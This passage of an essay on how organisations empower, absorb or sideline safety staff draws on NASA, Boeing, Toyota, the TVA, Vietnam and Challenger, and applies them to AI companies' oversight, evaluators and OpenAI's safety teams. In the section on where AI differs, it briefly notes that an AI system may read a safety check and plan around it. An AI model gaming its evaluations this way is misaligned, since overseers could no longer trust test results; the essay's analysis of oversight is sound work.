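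NASA gave this authority to named senior engineers from late 2004, but by 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, had replaced that arrangement. Chief engineers and safety officers now work alongside each programme but have a separate chain of command and separate funding. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Neither official fought the decision, and the flight went well. Their authority was therefore only advisory at the very top, where the most consequential decisions are made.

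Some of NASA's caution after the shuttle disasters has lasted. In August 2024 it decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule home empty and leave its two astronauts on the space station for months, although Boeing believed the capsule could carry them safely. NASA's leaders cited the disasters in explaining the decision. But in July 2025 nearly 300 current and former employees signed the Voyager Declaration, a public letter objecting to changes in the technical authority made for reasons other than safety. The signers were also fighting deep budget cuts, so they had more than one motive. Their complaint still suggests that, even after 20 years, employees could not assume the technical authority would be left intact.

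### Which conditions matter

| Condition | Case that supports it | Case that complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria set beforehand | Trial boards agree limits before they see results | Boards can still depart from the limits |
| Burden of proof on those who want to proceed | SUBSAFE; Columbia shows the reverse | Toyota's line keeps running until someone objects |
| Separate pay and promotion | Naval Reactors; Boeing shows the reverse | Toyota pays the workers who stop its line |
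| Direct access to evidence | Trial boards see results that the sponsor can't | Boeing's certifiers knew about MCAS and approved it |
| Routine use | Toyota's cord | Trial boards seldom stop a trial, but sponsors listen |
| An outside body that backs a refusal | AstraZeneca's trial; the FAA shows the reverse | Toyota's workers don't need one |

Toyota complicates three of the six conditions because stopping its line loses only minutes of production, so the company can trust thousands of workers with the power and ignore the occasional mistake. By abandoning torcetrapib, Pfizer lost a drug on which it had staked much of its future, and the board's advice prevailed because it had evidence nobody could dispute and the backing of regulators. An insider probably needs more protection and more outside support when the company has more to lose by stopping. The bank studies are consistent with this,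 as banks whose risk officers had high rank and pay tended to have smaller losses.

These cases can't show which condition matters most, because each organisation adopted several at once. They are also famous, and safety programmes that failed quietly are studied less often.

### Where AI differs

The Navy can check a pipe joint against a clear standard, but AI experts can see the same evidence and disagree about whether a model has crossed a line. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked Anthropic's assessment of the danger that AI would speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An officer who wants to stop a launch will struggle to win an argument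 over a threshold this open to interpretation.

AI deployment also has no equivalent of a trial's comparison group. Torcetrapib's board could count the deaths among similar patients who did not take the drug, but nobody can compare the world after a model's release with the same world without it. Inspecting a pipe joint also doesn't change how it behaves. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that an AI system may be able to read a safety check and plan around it, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it would be for a machine.

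AI companies also release new products much faster, which leaves less time for checking. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If checking time keeps growing relative to building time, the checkers are falling behind. Neither figure shows whether a system is safe, since a long review can still miss problems.

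Competition may be the largest difference between AI and these industries. A drug company that abandons a harmful drug doesn't expect a competitor to sell the same one next month, because regulators require evidence from every company. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed in November 2026 that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. No other company had to delay its own training. Boeing's race with Airbus is the closest parallel here, and also the case in which insiders failed worst.

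### Auditors, named owners and supervisors

Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) proposes one of the more modest remedies, an audit team inside the company that would check whether its safety practices work and report to the board instead of the executives who run those practices. The team could also receive concerns from staff. This would give directors a source of evidence that the chief executive doesn't control, which OpenAI's part-time safety committee could use. Schuett acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that internal audit would reduce risks from AI, and that a weak team could give false assurance. Auditors also don't stop anything themselves, so the proposal would improve access to evidence without changing who has the power to refuse.

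Rosenbacke and colleagues would start by giving every consequential decision a named owner. Before anyone acts on a decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision could still be reversed. The public would see a summary with the owner's name, but the challengers' names would stay confidential. Each AI agent would also have a named owner and an expiry date, after which it would stop unless somebody made the case for renewing it.

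Any company could do this next week, and the record might have shown who decided to release Astra with weakened monitoring. But too much personal blame can make people choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of surgeons who refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates down. They would therefore judge a decision by what its owner knew and did at the time rather than by how it turned out.

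Rosenbacke and colleagues next propose a supervisor who could stop a short list of actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. AI companies would pay into a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly, and the person with authority to stop work would not report to the chief executive. This is closer to Naval Reactors than anything AI companies now have. Because companies compete, the binding rules would take effect only after a set number of them had signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues support the plan with a list of fifty older mechanisms, from referees to quarantine, but they chose these as illustrations and concede that they are "principles, not proof".

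### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to giving outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR had begun this work by mid-October and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company.

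The first results show that the terms matter a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the deleted material could help other developers speed up. Readers at least know that material was cut and whether the findings depended on it, because METR had the right to disclose both.

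OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may not delete a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An engineer who privately warns an evaluator may therefore have no effect on the published report.

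*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends continuous assessment, public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, doubts that access is enough. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues note two differences that the comparison with banks leaves out. A bank does not choose whether to keep paying its supervisor, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to binding orders. Karpf (2026) similarly argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them.

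Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already called for such a power in June. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a federal law, including risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, but rejected a general pause. VandeHei and Allen report that the government would be able to block training or releases, and that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Since the law would bind every frontier developer in the country, an American company that stopped would no longer lose its place to an American rival, though companies abroad could still continue.

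David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out small ones. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they sell a single family of models, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. This is a serious objection to any rule that covers every model, but a weaker one to a rule that covers only the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. Even then, Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that oversight costs favour the largest developers and that shared supervisory services would only narrow the gap.

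Sacks is right that Anthropic has an interest in the rules. That is a reason to keep the company from writing them, but it doesn't justify having no rules. Karpf, who favours regulation, notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September 2026 also included a power to block unsafe models, though it would have overridden state AI laws, which Amodei mostly wants to keep. By early December, Congress had passed neither.

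Regulatory capture can also mean that officials come to serve the companies they regulate, and Boeing is the better warning about that kind. The FAA always had the power to refuse the 737 MAX a certificate. A government office that could block AI models would have the same weakness if its managers could overrule its experts at a company's request. The experts would therefore need a right to publish their objections or take them to Congress. The office would also have to be willing to use its power. Switzerland's bank regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

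## How do organisations absorb or sideline safety-minded staff?

An organisation can absorb or sideline a critic it employs instead of overruling them. An absorbed critic objects less or lends the organisation a good name, while sidelining moves the critic's work away from the decisions that matter. Neither requires a deliberate plan, and managers often do both because they are in a hurry or want to avoid unpleasantness. OpenAI's strongest acts of restraint came within three months of the latest change to its safety teams, although it has closed or moved those teams so often since 2024 that it looks like an obvious case of sidelining.

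### What Selznick found in Tennessee

The idea of co-optation comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick, who studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in the early 1940s. The TVA was a federal agency that built dams, sold electricity and made fertiliser in the American South. *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) defines co-optation as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off threats to its stability or existence. An organisation can do this by quietly sharing real power with a group strong enough to hurt it, or by publicly giving people some of the responsibility and routine work while keeping the power for itself.

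The TVA did both. It ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges and their county agents, who were close to the lobby for better-off farmers. These allies defended the TVA in Washington, which helped its electricity business survive, and in return they got a real say in its policies. The TVA's farm staff tried to keep out federal agencies that helped poor tenants and protected soil, and pressed the TVA to buy less land around its reservoirs for public use. Ordinary farmers got only the appearance of power, through local associations that formally helped to run the programme while the county agents made most of the decisions.

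Selznick's term "co-optation" covered newcomers who gained real power as well as those who got a seat but no power. Most people now use it only for the second group, and it has that narrower sense below. His findings suggest why safety staff often end up without power. The TVA gave power to people who had enough influence in Congress to wreck it, while the most a safety researcher can usually do is resign and embarrass the company. Safety researchers have more leverage when a company fears that many of them will leave at once.

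### Offices that don't touch decisions

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often set up offices and procedures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. Following the procedures closely would get in the way of daily work, so managers keep the two separate, a practice called decoupling. Nobody inspects the results closely, and everyone assumes everyone else is acting in good faith. An example would be an ethics committee that meets every month but never sees a product plan.

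Later researchers found cases of what Meyer and Rowan had theorised. James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) studied large US companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares, which investors tend to like. Many never carried out the plans, especially those whose chief executive had more power over the board. If AI companies behave similarly, a safety framework is most likely to be for show where nobody can remove the person in charge.

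Lauren Edelman's work shows that decoupling can also mislead courts. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do. Many employers responded by setting up anti-discrimination offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures, because they signal compliance whether or not they achieve it. In a study of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, she and her co-authors (2011) found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

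California's AI law leaves room for the same mistake, because large developers must publish and follow a safety framework but write most of it themselves. An official who checks only that a company has a safety committee, and not what the committee has changed, will learn very little.

### Ways of absorbing a critic

Leaders can weaken oversight by appointing overseers who already agree with them. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured the share of directors at large US companies who had joined after the chief executive took office. Where that share was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance and were paid more. Having directors who met the usual definition of independence did not offset this pattern if they had joined under the current chief executive. Successful chief executives also stay longer and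 so outlast more directors, which may explain part of the link. Still, the result gives reason to worry about OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the chief executive or a designee appoints its members each year.

Managers can keep a more independent insider in their job but control what that person learns. OpenAI's directors, for example, heard about the GPT-4 test in India only by chance. Managers can also control what the insider tells others. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added a review of research on sensitive topics and had in some cases asked its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

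Fortune (2024) reported a similar complaint from Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing itself and society for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most tasks. When he resigned that October after more than six years, he wrote that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could say in published research. Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about AGI's risks. The pressure may extend beyond safety. Windows Central relays a WIRED report in which unnamed sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy.

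These accounts come mostly from people who left. AI companies also have good reasons to review papers, since some would reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. But limits on publishing matter for deployment, because publishing is one of the few sources of leverage for an adviser who has no authority to stop a deployment.

Pay ties people to the company more openly. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign the agreement not to criticise it that the company then required of departing staff, and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take back shares, but owning them still gives employees a reason to stay. OpenAI was valued at $86 billion in a share sale planned for late 2023 and at $500 billion in one completed two years later. Ignoring dilution, an employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the first price would have had about $5.8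 million at the second. That employee would lose more by leaving before the shares vest, and gain more if launches go ahead on time. This doesn't prove that the money changed anybody's judgement, and some employees have given it up.

An organisation can also use a critic's reputation to reassure outsiders. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, US tobacco companies set up a research committee and hired Clarence Cook Little as its scientific director. Little was a well-known geneticist who had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. For years he told the public that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer. He seems to have been sincere, because he had long thought heredity was the main cause. His apparent sincerity made him more useful to the companies than someone paid to lie.

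Technology companies can also often benefit from the reputations of the safety-minded people they hire. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how Meta, Google and Twitter each responded to harms on their platforms by hiring idealistic people to build safeguards. Outsiders may worry less when they learn that such people work there, and Paul Christiano's seat on OpenAI's safety committee may reassure them in the same way. Whether they should be reassured depends on what those people have the power to stop.

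### The house doubter on Vietnam

The remaining way to absorb a critic is to give dissent a regular, harmless place. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked in the State Department and the White House until 1966, described this in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (The Atlantic, April 1968). He wanted to explain how a government full of intelligent people, many with private doubts, kept expanding the war.

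Thomson's main example was George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, who opposed escalation from early on. According to Thomson, Ball's colleagues encouraged him to act as the house doubter rather than shutting him out, and asked him from time to time to make the case against the war. This let Ball feel he had fought for what was right and the others feel they had heard the other side, with little unpleasantness. In July 1965 President Johnson listened to Ball argue against sending more troops. A week later Johnson announced an increase from 75,000 troops to 125,000, and the number had passed 300,000 by the time Ball resigned in September 1966.

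Ball rejected part of this account. He wrote in his memoirs that Johnson had called him a "devil's advocate" to hide a real split from outsiders, and he resented writers who treated his years of serious opposition as a performance. His memos were serious, but the label could still make his objections easier to discount, so he and Thomson can both be right.

Charlan Nemeth and co-authors (2001) found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when a member played devil's advocate. A company that appoints someone to argue against each launch may therefore benefit less than it expects, especially if everyone knows that person is required to object.

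Thomson called a related problem the "effectiveness trap". Officials who doubted the policy kept quiet, or gave in, so that they would still have influence when something more important came up. This reasoning is often sound on any one occasion, because an adviser who objects to everything soon stops getting invited to meetings, and the issue at hand may be minor. But the same reasoning applies at the next meeting, and an adviser who follows it every time never uses their influence.

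Gradual escalation makes the trap worse, because no single step seems worth a fight. Washington sent troops to Vietnam in stages, and AI companies similarly release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. A safety researcher can therefore always find a reason to wait for a more dangerous model before objecting. This trap differs from the self-justification that can follow years of going along, because people can fall into it without changing their minds about the danger.

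Thomson wrote after he had left, about a war he had come to oppose, and he could not know what his colleagues were thinking. Some officials who kept quiet may have agreed with the policy. His account is most useful as a description of how silence can seem reasonable to insiders, but it can't show how many people kept quiet for that reason.

### OpenAI's safety teams

Sidelining staff is simpler than absorbing them, because their beliefs don't have to change. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it, when both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research. Kokotajlo estimated that by August only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the risks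 of AGI remained. OpenAI also broke up Brundage's team when he left in October.

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it about 16 months later. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, so closing it removed an advocate for that mission but did not remove a check on launches.

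Four months earlier, Achiam had publicly criticised OpenAI for sending subpoenas to nonprofits that opposed its restructuring. He wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", and he acknowledged that he might be risking his career. No public evidence links the loss of his team to this criticism, and OpenAI gave him a senior title and kept him for several more months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he had left by mid-August 2026, as had Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams.

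In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the reorganisation, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

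Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave the reason in a memo obtained by WIRED: demands on safety were growing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had shortened. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, aidatumpoint objects to Glaese reporting to Chen. Chen's point about speed supports both sides, because if models come out faster, safety researchers need to be involved earlier but also need more protection from whoever wants the models out. An executive responsible for both research and safety can settle a conflict between them before the board or the public knows about it.

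Staff can also be too busy to have much influence, whatever their formal role. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned around the start of October 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays the essay and OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Thomson had noticed something similar in Washington, where exhausted officials had little energy left to rethink the war. A company can unintentionally sideline its safety staff by giving them a report to finish for every launch.

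None of this shows that safety staff fared worse than everyone else, because OpenAI reorganises constantly and AI researchers change employers often. To show that the company sidelines safety in particular, an outsider would need to know how often it closes other teams of similar size and how quickly their members leave, but OpenAI doesn't publish those figures.

### The dismissals of October 2026

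Dismissal is the clearest way to remove a critic, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is the most disputed case. On 1 October the company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later they published an open letter warning that their dismissal had frightened their colleagues.

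Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and says he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. According to Korbak and colleagues, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and checked with his managers throughout. Wang had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. The letter says she asked the IT department to remove her access, that the department failed to do so, and that she reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive email.

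OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader added that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included bringing in outside auditors and keeping models easy to monitor.

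The two sides agree on much of what happened but disagree about whether it broke the rules. The letter itself says that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. Some evidence favours the company, since nobody has reported that OpenAI dismissed anyone for signing the July petition for tools to slow AI development, which 394 of its employees signed, according to the letter. But signing a petition causes an employer much less trouble than talking every week to an organisation that is investigating it.

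In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, discusses Aschenbrenner's account, in which the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comments. Aschenbrenner also said he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

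The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may still have punished them more harshly because they were inconvenient. The best test would be to compare their treatment with that of product staff who mishandled similarly sensitive information. If OpenAI dismissed those staff too, that would support its explanation, and if it only warned them, that would support the researchers' explanation. The board's safety committee could ask for those records. Either way, researchers who can't tell what they are allowed to share will probably talk less to outsiders.

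### Does spreading safety work strengthen it?

OpenAI has defended several of these changes by arguing that safety belongs inside the research teams. As with ethics, people who work on a model every day hear about problems earlier and are harder to ignore than a department that sends reports. A safety researcher who helps train the model can also make it more honest from the start.

OpenAI's record since July 2026 gives this view some support. Jain was reporting to a research executive when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, largely because of faults its own researchers had found. The cancellation would be hard to explain if putting safety under research had silenced the safety staff. But the Hugging Face break-in became public in the same month as the reorganisation and would have made OpenAI more cautious under almost any structure.

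Spreading safety work across a company also makes it much harder to see whether the company is cutting it. A team with its own budget can at least complain when it doesn't get what it was promised. After the Superalignment team closed, OpenAI told US senators that its promise of a fifth of its computing power had always covered safety work across the whole company. Many kinds of research can count as safety work, including some that mainly make a product more reliable.

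Separating the job of making a model safe from the job of checking whether it is safe resolves much of the disagreement. Researchers who train models are best placed to make them safe, but checking them requires people whose bonus or promotion doesn't depend on the launch. The US Navy keeps those who certify its submarines apart from those who build them to a schedule for this reason. OpenAI could spread most of its safety researchers across the company and still keep a small group of testers who report to the board's committee.

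### Appointees who become more independent

Absorption sometimes fails, and appointees become more independent in office than the people who chose them expected. Economists call this the "Becket effect" when it happens with central bankers. The name refers to Thomas Becket, the chancellor whom Henry II of England made Archbishop of Canterbury in 1162, expecting a loyal friend at the head of the Church. Becket defended the Church against Henry until four of the king's knights murdered him in 1170. William McChesney Martin came to the Federal Reserve in 1951 straight from the Treasury, which wanted to keep its borrowing cheap, and then defended the Fed's freedom to raise interest rates. President Truman, who had appointed Martin, reportedly said only "Traitor" when he later passed him on a street in New York.

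The Becket effect is far from universal. Henry Chappell, Thomas Havrilesky and Rob Roy McGregor (1993) found that Democratic presidents' appointees to the Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates tended to favour looser policy than Republican presidents' appointees, so presidents were getting at least some of what they wanted. The effect probably also depends on the job. Federal Reserve governors have terms of up to 14 years, presidents can't dismiss them over policy, and they care what other economists think of them. Members of OpenAI's advisory group have little of that protection and mostly work in secret, so they have much less reason to surprise the person who appointed them.

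Critics inside an organisation can also change it, sometimes after being hired for show. András Tilcsik (2010) studied a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a new budgeting procedure largely for appearances, while officials kept making decisions informally. To maintain the appearance, the agency hired people trained in the procedure. They believed in it, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use it for real. A safety team set up to impress regulators might have the same effect on a company, if it lasts long enough.

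After protesting against the National Institutes of Health, AIDS activists in the United States won seats around 1990 on the committees that designed its drug trials. Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996) describes how they got researchers to relax rules that had kept many patients out. The activists also learned a lot of science, and some came to share the researchers' worries about weak evidence. In 1994 one group asked regulators not to approve a new drug early without a larger trial, which infuriated other activists who wanted it at once. The group's opponents thought the scientists had captured it, while its members attributed their change of view to what they had learned.

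### Telling co-optation from compromise

A critic who becomes more moderate, as those activists did, may have been persuaded, struck a bargain or been absorbed. Asking the critic doesn't help much, because all three feel like good sense to the critic. Counting how often the organisation takes the critic's advice can also mislead. In an invented example, two safety officers each have ten disputes with their companies, five over changes that would cost little and five over changes that would cost a lot.

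| Invented example | Officer C | Officer D |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap disputes won | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Costly disputes won | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All disputes won | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Both officers win half the time, but Officer C's company sometimes gives up something it badly wants, while Officer D's gives way whenever it would lose little and has conceded nothing important. The best way to tell compromise from co-optation is therefore to look at what happens when an insider objects to something the company values and nobody outside is pressing it to give way. If the company sometimes yields in these cases, it is compromising, but if it never does and still cites the insider as proof of its caution, it has co-opted them. Someone has to write down both sides' positions before the decision, because afterwards each side will remember having wanted something close to the result.

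OpenAI gave something up both when it delayed Astra and when it cancelled GPT-6.1, which counts against the idea that its safety staff are there only for show. But journalists, officials and its own employees were watching closely when it made those decisions. The harder test will be a dispute in which the company stands to lose something while nobody outside is paying attention. Outsiders will learn the result only if the company keeps a record and lets someone independent read it.

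## How do insiders come to justify decisions they once opposed?

Insiders who give in under pressure usually know that they lost. If they later find good reasons for the decision, they stop seeing it as a defeat and defend it to others. This is rationalization if they found the reasons after making the choice but believe the reasons came first. Experiments give fairly good evidence that people's judgement shifts towards the side they work for, even when they are paid to be accurate. It is much harder to show that a particular person is rationalizing, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a promise to pause is one case where it is hard to tell.

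### How people excuse a decision

The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people who do harm usually keep their moral standards but stop applying them to what they are doing. He called this moral disengagement and listed eight ways of doing it. Some, such as treating victims as less than human, are typical of atrocities, but others could happen in any workplace: giving the act a mild name, comparing it with something worse, or leaving the responsibility to a boss or a group. An engineer would be using all three by calling a known fault a "residual risk", noting that a rival's model is worse, and adding that a committee signed off.

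Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) surveyed staff at prisons in three southern US states. Members of execution teams showed the most moral disengagement, and staff who comforted the families showed the least. But the survey can't show whether the work caused the disengagement, because people already comfortable with executions may have been more willing to join the teams.

Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick (2004) described another process, ethical fading, in which people stop noticing the moral side of a decision. They then need no excuse, because they think they are making an ordinary business or engineering choice. In an earlier experiment of theirs, people played factory managers deciding how much to cut pollution. Those who faced a small fine and weak inspections cut less than those who faced no fine, and were more likely to see the choice as a business matter. A weakly enforced safety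 framework could have a similar effect, if staff stop asking whether a model is safe and ask only whether it complies with the framework.

Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand (2003) explained how excuses spread through an organisation. A bad decision becomes routine, so people repeat it without reconsidering it. Colleagues develop shared reasons for the routine, and newcomers learn both together in small steps. By the time newcomers understand the whole practice, they have already taken part in it. They were writing about corruption, however, and drew largely on known cases. Releasing a risky model is usually lawful, and people who support the release often argue for it openly.

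Some well-known experiments in this field have failed to replicate. One found that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but a 2018 replication at 19 laboratories found no such effect. Another found that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom. The researchers who ran it failed to replicate it in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper the next year after outside researchers found signs of fabricated data. A company shouldn't expect a pledge or a reminder about ethics to keep its staff honest.

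The evidence is more mixed for cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people change their beliefs to match what they have freely done. In a 2024 replication at 39 laboratories, students wrote essays in favour of a policy they opposed, and their views moved towards the essay. But whether they had felt free to refuse made no difference, although the theory predicts that it should. Arguing for a position does seem to change people's opinions, but psychologists are unsure why.

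### Judging a company while working for one side

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people can argue for one side and then judge impartially. They put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The advisers first reported to their clients, then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

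The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The way the researchers paid the advisers made no significant difference to this bias, even though those on a fixed fee gained nothing by favouring their client. The advisers knew that their role had affected their estimates, but not by how much. The sellers' advisers thought it had raised theirs by about $0.9 million and the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, which together account for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

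A second experiment with another 112 people found a similar gap, and getting to know the client first did not significantly widen it. But each experiment had only 56 advisers, so Moore and colleagues could easily have missed moderate effects of pay or friendship. Payments of a few dollars are also weak evidence about the effect of shares worth millions.

Professionals showed a smaller bias. The researchers gave 139 auditors five difficult accounting cases. Auditors who imagined the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The cases were hypothetical, and the consent form warned the auditors that the study was about bias. Broekema, Strohmaier and colleagues' *Are Business Valuators Biased?* also found, in two later experiments with 331 participants, that a client's interests affected valuations.

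In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues called the wider pattern "moral seduction", because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Punishing dishonesty does little about this, since they believe what they are saying. A safety researcher who spends the morning explaining to a regulator why a model is safe may be a worse judge of it in the afternoon, which is another reason to have different people defend a model and evaluate it.

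### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes people who mostly followed the rules while gradually changing what counted as acceptable, a process she called the normalization of deviance. She had expected to find that managers broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

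The shuttle's original design assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings that sealed the joints. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one ring by about a twentieth of an inch. Tests suggested that a ring could lose nearly twice as much and still seal, and most joints had a second ring as a backup, so the engineers judged the damage an acceptable risk. More flights came back with damaged rings, and each safe return seemed to confirm that judgement. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that gas had blown past the main ring in two joints. That April, a main ring failed and its backup was damaged too. The engineers found an explanation each time, and the flights continued.

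In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his managers in writing that the problem could kill a crew. His memo counts somewhat against Vaughan's account, because at least one insider had not come to see the damage as normal.

The evening before the Challenger launch, forecasters predicted temperatures well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers disputed the evidence, partly because O-rings had also suffered damage on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to put on his "management hat", and Lund changed his mind. The company then approved the launch over the objections of Boisjoly and a colleague.

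Boisjoly later testified that engineers normally had to prove a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. In Vaughan's reading, NASA's managers thought they were only asking for solid data, as they usually did. Requiring such data before a launch protects the crew, but requiring it before a delay makes an unsafe launch more likely.

Better evidence was available, but Thiokol's engineers had left out the flights with undamaged rings. Across the 23 earlier flights whose boosters had been recovered, all four launched below 65°F had damage in the type of joint that later failed, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights. The engineers had a few hours to make their case, and nobody thought to make that comparison.

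### How small steps add up

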